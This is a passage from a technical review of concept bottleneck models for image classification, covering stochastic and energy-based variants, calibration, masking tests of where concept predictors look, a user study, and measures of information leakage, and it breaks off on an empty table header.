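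The person also answered only "present", not the number 2, so the model needs a rule for turning that answer into a logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the logit's training values, but this can go wrong when a correction spreads to other concepts. If the predicted logit for "black wings" is 3 and the 95th percentile is 2.5, confirming the black wings lowers the logit, and the model then lowers its estimate for the tail as well. A very large value would instead outweigh the image's evidence about the other concepts.

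Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore restrict the new value to a confidence region, the set of logits that are still plausible under the model's own distribution. Within this region, they choose the value that makes the person's answer most probable, moving only toward that answer. For a single concept and a 99% region, this moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, η₁ would become 2.58 and the probability of a black tail would be 0.89. The value of 2 corresponds roughly to a 95% region. Because the step is proportional to the corrected logit's standard deviation, its effect on another logit depends only on their correlation and the other logit's standard deviation. The label predictor always receives the corrected concept as an exact 0 or 1.

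### Calibration and correction curves

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often concepts are present, so that about 80% of the concepts it gives a probability of about 0.8 are present. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the mean predicted probability and the actual share of concepts present, taken over groups of predictions with similar probabilities. The table gives it in percentage points, and lower is better. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has no concept labels, so the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to decide which of 143 concepts proposed by the language model GPT-3 were present.

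| Model | CUB task accuracy | CUB calibration error | CIFAR-10 task accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.7% | 2.44 | 69.7% | 4.93 |
| Concept embedding model | 69.6% | 3.25 | 72.2% | 7.11 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 69.2% | 2.73 | 68.9% | 6.07 |
| Stochastic CBM, global matrix | 68.2% | 2.33 | 70.7% | 2.88 |
| Stochastic CBM, matrix per image | 69.9% | 1.85 | 71.7% | 2.22 |

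The autoregressive CBM, an earlier way to model dependencies, predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the image and all the concepts before it. It had the lowest calibration error on a synthetic dataset (13.5, against 15.6 for the better stochastic CBM), but it has to compute its concepts one at a time and took 15 times as long as the other models to make predictions.

Modelling dependencies had little effect on task accuracy before any corrections. Calibration improved a lot on CIFAR-10 but only a little on CUB, where the hard CBM was already off by only 2.4 points. On CIFAR-10, however, the probabilities match CLIP's decisions, which may differ from a person's.

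The advantage was clearer when a simulated expert corrected concepts, starting with those whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. Concept and task accuracy both rose faster for the stochastic CBMs than for the other models, especially over the first few corrections, which a real user is most likely to make. The autoregressive CBM matched or overtook them in task accuracy only when the expert had corrected nearly every concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this late advantage to its label predictor, which was trained on true concepts. The concept embedding models did poorly, but the researchers had trained them without their usual random interventions so that no model would be trained to handle corrections.

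When the expert corrected CIFAR-10 concepts in random order, the first corrections raised the stochastic CBMs' concept accuracy without a matching rise in task accuracy. The researchers suspect that noise in the CLIP labels is the cause. The method scaled to 892 concepts on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, although the matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts.

### Adding the matrix to a trained CBM

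A hospital may be unable to retrain a CBM it already uses, because it lacks the original data or because a regulator has approved the model as it stands. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trained CBM frozen, uses its concept logits as the means, and trains only a small module that supplies the covariance matrix. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly.

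The table shows their results on CUB with one global matrix. The curve score is the area under the graph of task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, scaled so that 1 is perfect.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Curve score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 67.4% | 94.9% | 0.955 | 2.0 hours |
| Stochastic CBM, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 94.5% | 0.967 | 2.3 hours |
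| Original CBM plus matrix | 68.4% | 94.9% | 0.968 | 12 minutes |
| The same, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 94.9% | 0.970 | 3.9 hours |

The 12 minutes do not include training the original CBM. Training a CBM and then adding the module takes about as long as training a stochastic CBM, so the method saves time only for those who already have a CBM. With a matrix for each image, the added module took 11 minutes and reached 68.7%, almost the same as the 68.6% of a stochastic CBM trained from scratch.

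The curve score slightly overstates how useful the post-hoc method is to a user, because it counts the hundredth correction as much as the first. The stochastic CBM trained from scratch improved faster than the basic post-hoc version over the first few corrections. The version in the last row of the table was trained with random corrections to 20% of the concepts, which helped later in the curve but removed the time saving.

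Hoffmann and colleagues also compared rules for turning a person's answer into a logit, and found that none was always best. Setting the probability close to 0 or 1 usually gave the best or nearly the best task accuracy. The confidence-region rule often gave better concept accuracy, especially when each image had its own matrix. They tested only on CUB, so which rule would suit other data is unclear.

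*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* adds unnamed variables to the covariance matrix to capture information that an incomplete set of concepts leaves out. Correcting a named concept then also changes any unnamed variables correlated with it.

### One energy for image, concepts and label

A covariance matrix describes concepts in pairs and links their logits linearly. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use neural networks to score whole combinations instead. The score is an energy, a number that is low when an image x, a list of concepts c and a task label y fit together well:

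E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c · E_concept(x, c) + λ_g · E_global(c, y)

The first network scores how well the species fits the image. The second does the same for each concept separately. The third scores how well the concepts fit the species and one another, without using the image. A combination's probability is proportional to e^(−E), where E is its energy, so lowering E by 1 makes the combination about 2.7 times as probable.

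Suppose a person has confirmed that the wings are black, and the model still has to predict the tail and the species. With two possible species, four combinations of tail and species remain. The energies here are illustrative.

| Tail | Species | Energy | e^(−E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Crow | 1 | 0.368 |
| Black | Herring gull | 4 | 0.018 |
| Not black | Crow | 3 | 0.050 |
| Not black | Herring gull | 3 | 0.050 |

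The last column adds up to 0.486. The two rows with a black tail account for 0.386 of this, so the probability of a black tail is 0.386 / 0.486, or 79%. The same calculation for the two crow rows gives 86%. In general, the probability of a set of unobserved concepts given the observed ones is

P(c_unobserved | x, c_observed) = Σ_y e^(−E(x, c, y)) / Σ_c′ Σ_y e^(−E(x, c′, y))

where c′ runs over every list of concepts that agrees with the observed values. The same energy can also answer questions about the model itself, such as how probable a black crown is for a given species with a black bill.

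The exact sum has too many terms to compute for CUB. Even after a person has confirmed 12 of the 112 concepts, the other 100 have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore let each concept take any value between 0 and 1, use gradient descent to search for a combination with low energy, and round the values to give final outputs of 0 or 1. They report no calibration scores and leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

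On CUB, the energy-based model got all 112 concepts right in 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for a concept embedding model and 36.4% for a plain CBM, although their accuracy on individual concepts differed by less than one percentage point. If the concept embedding model made its errors independently, it would get every concept right in only about 2% of images. So errors already cluster in ordinary models, and the energy-based model concentrates them in still fewer images.

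Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has captured how concepts interact. On CUB, though, a model can also get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species, since all images of a species share the same labels. The results on other datasets fit that explanation. On AwA2, which also labels whole classes, the model led the next best by 5 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled image by image, it led by only half a point, and the runner-up was ProbCBM, which has no links between concepts. The CelebA test also used only eight concepts, so there were fewer dependencies to exploit.

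Another difficulty is that the first network connects the image directly to the species, so the model is not strictly a bottleneck. On CUB, this direct path alone classified 82.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 72.6% for the path through the concepts alone and 81.2% for the full model. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from the path that bypasses the concepts.

The effect is visible when a simulated expert corrects concepts. However many concepts the expert corrected, the energy-based model had higher concept accuracy than a plain CBM and a concept embedding model, but lower task accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain that in a strict bottleneck even a few correct concepts can change the answer. Their model still uses direct evidence from the image as well.

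### What better calibration shows about meaning

Calibration helps a user decide which concepts to check. If concepts predicted with a probability of 0.95 are wrong one time in twenty, the user can skip them and check the ones near 0.5. But calibration, like concept accuracy, depends only on how well outputs match labels, so a network that predicts belly colour from the species could still be perfectly calibrated on CUB.

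Links between concepts make it harder to tell where a probability came from. In the worked example, the probability of a black tail rose to 0.83 only because someone had mentioned the wings. That inference is sound when the tail is unseen, but a user who sees only the 0.83 cannot tell whether it came from the tail or from the wings. CUB's labels make this problem more likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that a matrix for each image can capture the dataset's class structure, so a correction about the wings may work partly by narrowing down the species, and may change concepts that have no visible connection to wings.

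### When a learned correlation fails

Suppose a bird has black wings and a white tail, a combination that was rare in training. The model correctly predicts that the tail is not black, giving "black tail" a logit of −1 and a probability of 0.27. A person then confirms that the wings are black. With the covariance from the earlier example, this adds 1.6 to the tail's logit, raising it to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, so the model now wrongly predicts a black tail. In a plain CBM, confirming the wings would not have changed the tail's output.

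Strong evidence in the image offers some protection. If the tail's logit had been −4, it would have risen only to −2.4, and the model would still have predicted "not black" with a probability of 92%. A separate matrix for each image could help more, by giving the tail a small covariance with the wings whenever the tail is clearly visible, but the network must learn when to do this from the same training images. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that a person could also edit entries of the matrix directly, though they have not tested this.

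Xu and colleagues tested their energy-based model on images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, following an earlier experiment by Koh and colleagues. The model classified 58.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the best of the earlier CBMs. They conclude that it is more robust to spurious correlations. However, the test changed only the correlations between birds and backgrounds. Each species kept its usual concepts, so the links between concepts remained valid and could help the model recover from a misleading background.

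A direct test would have to change which concepts occur together. The robot generator of Skirzyński and colleagues could be used for this, because it lets researchers set how often each combination of body parts appears. They could train a model on robots in which two parts nearly always appear together, test it on robots in which they do not, and count how often a correct answer about one part makes the prediction for the other wrong.

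### What people do with the concepts

In nearly all of these experiments, the corrections came from the test set's own labels, and newer work such as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still does this. Such a simulated expert never misses an error, and on CUB it can even supply the colour of a belly that isn't visible in the image. CUB is also an odd choice for measuring practical value. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 CBM papers used it, and they list it among the datasets for which correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose.

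*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested 705 participants in two online studies. In one, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar task with rather subjective concepts such as time pressure. In the other, participants told two species of sparrow apart, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see, such as a striped chest. Each model had six concepts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support, except for some late recruits to the bird study, whom they placed in groups that had too few people.

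Everyone classified ten items without feedback. Participants with support saw eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified. The table shows how often participants chose the correct answer.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

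For emails, every kind of support helped, but showing the concepts was not significantly better overall than showing the label alone. Concepts did help on emails the model got wrong, where participants who saw the label and fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than participants without support, but their lead over the label-only group was not significant.

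More than a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did so. In the bird study, excluding them raised that group's accuracy to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label alone (p = 0.049). People who chose to use the feature may have been more engaged. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no such difference for emails. Even so, the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

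Participants were far from the ideal expert and left most errors in place. They changed 22% of the email concepts and 33% of the bird concepts that disagreed with the reference labels, and 9% and 5%, respectively, of those that agreed. In the bird study, participants were right on 88% of the items where they changed something and 79% of the others. The email study showed no benefit. This may be partly because the email concepts were subjective, since two of the researchers who independently labelled the items agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the bird concepts.

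Wrong concepts may also make users trust a model less even when its answer is right. In an exploratory analysis of bird images that the model had classified correctly, participants who could not change the concepts seemed less likely to follow the model when more concepts were wrong. Participants who could change them showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but neither group's trend was significant on its own, and no image had more than two wrong concepts.

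Both studies used plain CBMs, in which a mistaken change affects one concept. In a stochastic CBM, the same change would also shift every concept correlated with it. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the user's answer as true and that handling uncertain users needs further research. Whether real users would gain from corrections that spread depends on how often those users are right, and the published curves are based on the assumption that users are always right.

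## Masking tests: does a concept predictor look at the right part of the image?

A masking test checks whether a trained model's concept predictor uses the right part of the image by hiding parts whose locations have been recorded. If an output named "wing colour" depends on the wing, hiding the wing should change the output, and hiding the feet should not. Concept accuracy and calibration cannot check this because they only compare outputs with labels.

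### What saliency maps can show

The first evidence came from saliency maps, a less direct method than masking. A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) mainly used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of images that runs from random noise to the photograph.

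On CUB, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The joint CBM gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, but joint training was not the only cause. The independent CBM, whose concept predictor never learns from species labels, produced similar maps.

Such maps can give reason to suspect that a concept predictor looks at the wrong part of the image, but they cannot show whether it does. They describe the effect of small changes to pixels, not what would happen if the wing were missing. A blurred map may also be due more to the method used to produce it than to the model, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Even a map centred on the wing would not show whether the output depends on the wing's colour or its outline.

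Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored the maps by drawing a 90 × 90 pixel box around the strongest point of each one and checking whether the annotated part lay inside. Plain CBMs built on eight different image networks scored between 11.7% and 26.2%. The researchers also removed the bird's head from one photograph, and the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased a bird's bill and still got confident predictions about the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of those three predictions stayed confident with the whole head erased.

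### Locality and the worst case

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, by Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, used measurements instead of such single examples. It defines a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels sufficient to determine the concept. A predictor respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its output.

The first metric, locality leakage, looks for the most damaging change. (It is separate from information leakage, despite the name.) For an image x and k concepts, it is

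(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

where x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region of concept j. A value of 0 means that nothing outside the region matters, and 1 means that outside changes can reverse every output completely.

Raman and colleagues measured leakage on artificial images with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were "triangle" and "square" at each position. They chose the shapes independently, so the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. Every model reached perfect accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 in all of them and above 0.9 in networks of seven layers. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images did not bring leakage much below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

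These figures are less alarming than they look, because the search can produce images unlike any the model will be given in practice, and neural networks are generally vulnerable to such attacks. High leakage shows that pixels outside the region can control the output, but they may not do so in ordinary images.

### Hiding one part at a time

The masking test measured the average change in a concept's output when the researchers hid either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region. CUB gives a centre point for each body part, so they blacked out the pixels within 30% of the image width of the relevant part's centre, except those closer to another part. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object, and took ten kinds of object as concepts. The label-free CBM in the table learns its concepts without human concept labels.

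| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Plain CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
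| | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The plain CBM's result on the shapes is close to the ideal average change of 0.5. An ideal model is certain and correct on every image, and gives the same output p whenever the shape is hidden. If the concept is present in half the images, the average change is ½(1 − p) + ½p = 0.5 for any p. The same kind of model had a locality leakage of 1.000, so a network can be completely vulnerable to attacks outside the concept's region and still use the right shape in normal images.

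On CUB, that selectivity nearly disappears. Hiding the relevant part changed the plain CBM's output by 0.113, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part, so most of the effect seems to be a general reaction to a damaged image. The small size of both changes is weaker evidence of a problem, because most concepts are absent from most birds. For example, the output for "red wing" on a black-winged bird can reasonably stay near zero when the wing is hidden.

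The researchers therefore also looked at just the tail predictions that the model made with at least 75% confidence. Even large masks over the tail did not change these predictions much. Filling the masks with average values instead of black gave similar results on CUB.

Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem of absent concepts by testing only those that were present. When they blurred the matching body part, a concept embedding model's score for the concept fell by an average of 0.034, which was 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The label predictor responded to a change in the embeddings that a user would barely see in the concept scores.

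### Whether probabilistic embeddings help

On birds, they did not. ProbCBM's output changed by less than 0.01 whichever part was hidden, so it was stable but no more closely tied to the right part. On the shapes, ProbCBM reduced locality leakage from 1.000 to 0.635, and the concept embedding model reduced it to 0.724. But both became much worse at separating the relevant shape from the other one. (The masking figures for the shapes need some caution, because the caption of the study's own table describes that test as omitted.)

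ProbCBM's strongest result is on COCO, where hiding the right object had three times the effect of hiding another, compared with 1.5 times for the plain CBM. But the absolute difference between the two effects was smaller for ProbCBM, at 0.016 compared with 0.049 for the plain CBM. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and ProbCBM where possible, arguing that richer representations help to distinguish concepts, but their masking results offer little support for that advice. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the same CUB figures as a sign that the outputs are insensitive to the concept's region, which fits the table better.

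The result doesn't contradict ProbCBM's own occlusion test. The locality study measured only the concept's probability, while the occlusion test counted how often uncertainty rose, and a distribution can widen while its probability stays the same. But it is doubtful how far users can rely on a rise in uncertainty as a warning, because Penaloza and colleagues often found ProbCBM confident about concepts that were hard to see.

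### Why correct labels do not prevent the problem

Suppose "black wings" and "black tail" agree in 95% of training images. A predictor that looks only at the wings and gives the same answer for both concepts will be wrong about the tail in 5% of images. If the two concepts always agree, it will never be wrong, and any loss computed from the concept labels will be the same for it as for a predictor that looks at the tail, even when every label is present and correct.

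Raman and colleagues give a version for several clues. If each of s clues appears in at least a fraction β of images and predicts the concept with an error of at most α, then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the clues occurred independently. The colours of neighbouring body parts are not independent, so for real birds the formula is more useful as an illustration of the danger than as an estimate of its size.

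Heidemann and colleagues produced the effect under controlled conditions. They generated scenes containing two to four solid shapes and varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They then tested the models on scenes in which the two were unrelated. Accuracy on the torus stayed high, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. When the shapes always appeared together in training, the model learned the easier shape, the torus, and used it to predict both. It recognised the torus 99.5% of the time but was right about the icosphere only 43.1% of the time.

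Removing the icosphere from the scene revealed the failure, because the model often still predicted that it was there. An ordinary test set, with the same correlation as the training data, had not revealed it.

CUB's species-level labels make such correlations much stronger, because anything that identifies the species predicts all of its concepts. For example, in the patch-based model of Saralajew and colleagues, which was trained on these labels, masking the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but masking other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135.

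Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, separated this cause from labelling errors. Their images showed three playing cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and every labelled card was visible. When the card combinations varied, saliency maps attributed 70% to 80% of the positive influence on most concepts to the correct card. In another version, each type of poker hand always consisted of the same three cards. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most maps no longer highlighted the correct card. The exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two different hands. The two and four of hearts appeared only together, so the model could not learn from the training data which was which.

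The experiment also shows that plain CBMs can learn the right regions without a new architecture, but they need examples in which the concepts do not occur together. When such examples are rare, giving them more weight helps. At a correlation of 0.94, Heidemann and colleagues raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% this way. Reweighting cannot help at a correlation of 1, because the data contain no such examples.

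Changing the architecture can limit which parts of the image a concept predictor uses. Huang and colleagues compute concepts from local features and report location scores of 42% to 71%, but they took these scores from the model's own maps and used a separate saliency method for the plain CBMs. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) goes further, with a medical model whose concepts provably cannot depend on masked regions. However, that model needs extra supervision to learn its masks, and the guarantee doesn't establish that it interprets the visible regions correctly.

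### When inference from context is good enough

People also infer what they cannot see. A birdwatcher who recognises a crow from its head will say that its hidden tail is black, and will usually be right. Raman and colleagues accept that a model must use something like chest colour to predict the colour of a hidden tail, but they object that a concept predicted this way no longer explains the model's decision and is less robust to irrelevant changes.

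The reply exposes a weakness in the half of the masking test that hides the tail. If the output stays the same, the model may never have used the tail, or it may have used the tail when it was visible and relied on the head when it wasn't, as a person would. Hiding the head while leaving the tail visible is more informative, because a predictor that uses the tail should then give the same answer. An image in which the head and tail conflict, such as a crow's body with a white tail, is better still. Heidemann's uncorrelated scenes work on this principle.

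Inferring a concept from context is good enough when a user only wants its most probable value and the new images resemble the training images. Someone filling in missing entries in a bird catalogue needs "black tail" to be correct, and it matters little whether the predictor used the tail or the head. Inference from context is also good enough when the concept is used to predict the species, as long as the usual combinations of features hold.

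Inferring a concept from other parts of the image is not good enough when the user treats the concept as an observation. A radiologist who sees "fracture" in the output may take it as a second opinion on the bone, but if the model inferred it from other findings in the same X-ray, it adds no independent evidence about the bone. Such inference is also not good enough for corrections, because the user bases those on the part itself. Checking a crow's tail matters most when the tail is unusual, but a predictor that relies on the head will confidently output "black tail" even if the tail is white.

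## A bird classifier with too few concepts: is information leakage harmful?

A concept predictor that infers from a crow's head that its tail is black uses more of the image than the concept requires. The number it outputs for "black tail" may also give the label predictor more information about the species than the tail's colour could, which is called information leakage. Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove, but a CBM whose vocabulary lacks concepts that the task needs cannot be fully accurate without it.

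The usual definition compares each learned concept with the true one. Mutual information, I(A;B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the task label. The representation leaks if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

for some other concept j. Extra information about the label is task leakage, and extra information about another concept is interconcept leakage.

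### How a probability can carry a code

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish four equally common species and its only concept is "black wings". The numbers are illustrative.

| Species | Black wings (true) | Large (true, not in the vocabulary) | Output for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Raven | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Herring gull | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Arctic tern | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

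Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits of information. The true concept, wing colour, supplies 1 bit, because it separates crows and ravens from gulls and terns. The model's output supplies both bits, because it has a different value for each species. The output also reveals whether the bird is large, which the true wing colour does not. It therefore has 1 bit of task leakage and 1 bit of interconcept leakage, yet rounding it gives the correct wing colour every time.

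Joint training rewards this code. Outputting 0.95 instead of 0.99 for a crow raises the concept loss by only 0.04. Without the code, the model could only assign crow and raven equal probability, which gives a classification loss of 0.69.

Leakage becomes harmful when a person intervenes. If a user looks at a crow and confirms that its wings are black, the value for black wings changes from 0.95 to 1. That is closest to the raven's value, so the classifier changes its answer from crow to raven, even though the user was right about the wings.

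If a one-bit concept prediction always equals the true concept, it contains no additional information, so it can leak only by being wrong for some birds, which lowers concept accuracy. A probability can leak information even when its rounded value is always right, so concept accuracy doesn't detect the problem.

### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor never learns from the task labels, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were therefore absent from every image. They then froze the concept predictor and trained a label predictor to decide from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. Because the true concepts never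 varied, they were useless for this task and accuracy should have been 50%, but the label predictor reached 69%.

The probabilities were useful because they varied slightly from image to image. A network's confidence that a digit is not a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits. These distances partly followed the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked in the same way, and leaked more as their number increased.

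In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues removed a concept that the task needed. The data had three independent concepts, each present half the time, and the label was positive if at least two were present. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A network that received only two of the true concepts reached 0.875. No model can do better with those two concepts, because the label is uncertain whenever they differ, and in a quarter of all pairs of a positive and a negative example, both examples are uncertain in this way. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two outputs predicted the missing concept with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75, whereas a pure output would have given 0.5.

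The researchers then added an unnamed unit to the bottleneck, hoping it would encode the missing concept and leave the named ones free of leaked information. It did not do so consistently, and sometimes it also encoded information about the named concepts. Adding capacity does not by itself determine where the model puts the extra information.

Leakage also makes the label predictor misleading to interpret. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model in which a predicted "increase in tremors" strongly indicates Parkinson's disease. If that prediction carries leaked information, its usefulness doesn't show that real tremors are closely associated with the disease in the data.

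### Hard concepts and side channels

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to a set of concepts that is insufficient for the task and a concept predictor that is not expressive enough. They keep the concepts as hard bits and add a side channel of unnamed bits for information the named concepts leave out. They also use an autoregressive concept predictor to capture how concepts depend on one another. When a person corrects one concept, the model estimates the effect on the others by drawing weighted samples (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025).

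According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel raises accuracy but sacrifices interpretability and the ability to intervene. If the unnamed bits identify the species, the label predictor can learn to ignore the named concepts, and correcting one then doesn't change the predicted species.

Without a side channel, hard bits block the kind of code in the bird example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tests on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the label. A CBM that used probabilities still classified most examples correctly, but rounding the concepts to bits cut its accuracy to about 50%, as expected without leakage. Running the network several times with random parts switched off and averaging the rounded predictions preserved a measure of uncertainty. Averaging the unrounded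 predictions let some leakage back in.

Stochastic CBMs get similar protection because they average their predictions over random bits. With one concept of probability p, the average is p times the prediction for "present" plus 1 − p times the prediction for "absent". Moving p from 0.95 to 0.99 can therefore change a species' probability by at most 0.04, however large the weights are, so the model would give a crow and a raven almost the same prediction.

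Many hard concepts together can still carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. The definition of leakage given above misses this because it covers only one or two concepts at a time. This helps explain why some researchers call hard concepts leak-free by definition while others report that they leak.

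### Measuring leakage

Two models can have the same accuracy and very different amounts of leakage. Parisini and colleagues, in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two CBMs on images of coloured three-dimensional shapes, one with a concept loss weight of 0.1 and the other with a weight of 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every task label correctly. When a simulated expert then set all the concepts to their true values, the first model's task accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%.

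To measure the difference directly, they define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for each concept:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the entropy of the task label, so the score runs from 0 to 1. In the bird example it is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts in a similar way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

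The score for a pair of concepts is positive when the two learned concepts share more information than the true ones do. A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

The researchers then checked whether the scores predict how a model behaves under intervention. They trained CBMs with different concept weights, using either probabilities or logits, and set every concept to its true value. They then measured how much less accurate each model was than a label predictor trained on true concepts. The table shows how this gap correlates with CTL, ICL and an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which uses small networks to predict each concept from the representations of the others.

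| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Six artificial datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |

CTL beat the older measure on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. ICL's correlation was significant on five, and it did slightly worse than the older measure on three. CTL accounts for about half of the variation between models on CUB (a correlation of 0.72) and about a quarter on skin lesions (0.49). The scores are useful for comparing models during design but too imprecise to predict what a correction will do in a particular model.

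Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, which included a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when a linear label predictor had to learn a task that was not linear in the concepts. Logits leaked more than probabilities, and weak concept supervision increased leakage.

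They warn that successful interventions do not prove a model is free of leakage. If correct concepts make the answers worse, the model certainly leaks, but a leaky model's answers can also improve. In a concept embedding model, a correction selects the vector for "present" or the one for "absent", and the random interventions during training always select the one that matches the true label. The network can therefore lower its loss by storing more information about the species in that vector than in the other. When a user makes a correct intervention, the model uses this extra information, and accuracy rises for a reason that has little to do with the concept. The researchers call this alignment leakage, and they found it on CUB and one artificial dataset but not on the other three they tested.

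### The argument that there is no bottleneck

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from how CBMs are trained. The concept loss requires each representation to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing more. In the extreme case, the representation of "black wings" could encode the whole photograph and still have a perfect concept loss.

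Their minimal CBM adds the missing requirement as a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that representation Zⱼ contains about the image X beyond the concept Cⱼ. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty pulls the representation towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and grows with the squared distance from that value. Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the penalty pulls their representations of that concept towards the same value and removes the differences that could serve as a code. This also makes interventions straightforward, because there is a known value to insert for "present" and for "absent".

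To test for leakage, the researchers held back some attributes from the vocabulary. They measured how much a model's representation reduced uncertainty about these attributes for someone who already knew all the true concepts. On CUB, the vocabulary was 12 randomly chosen attribute groups, and the hidden attributes were 15 other groups. On MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm with an object, the task was to identify the object's shape, and the hidden attribute was the horizontal position.

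| Model | Robot arm: hidden information | Robot arm: task accuracy | CUB: hidden information | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
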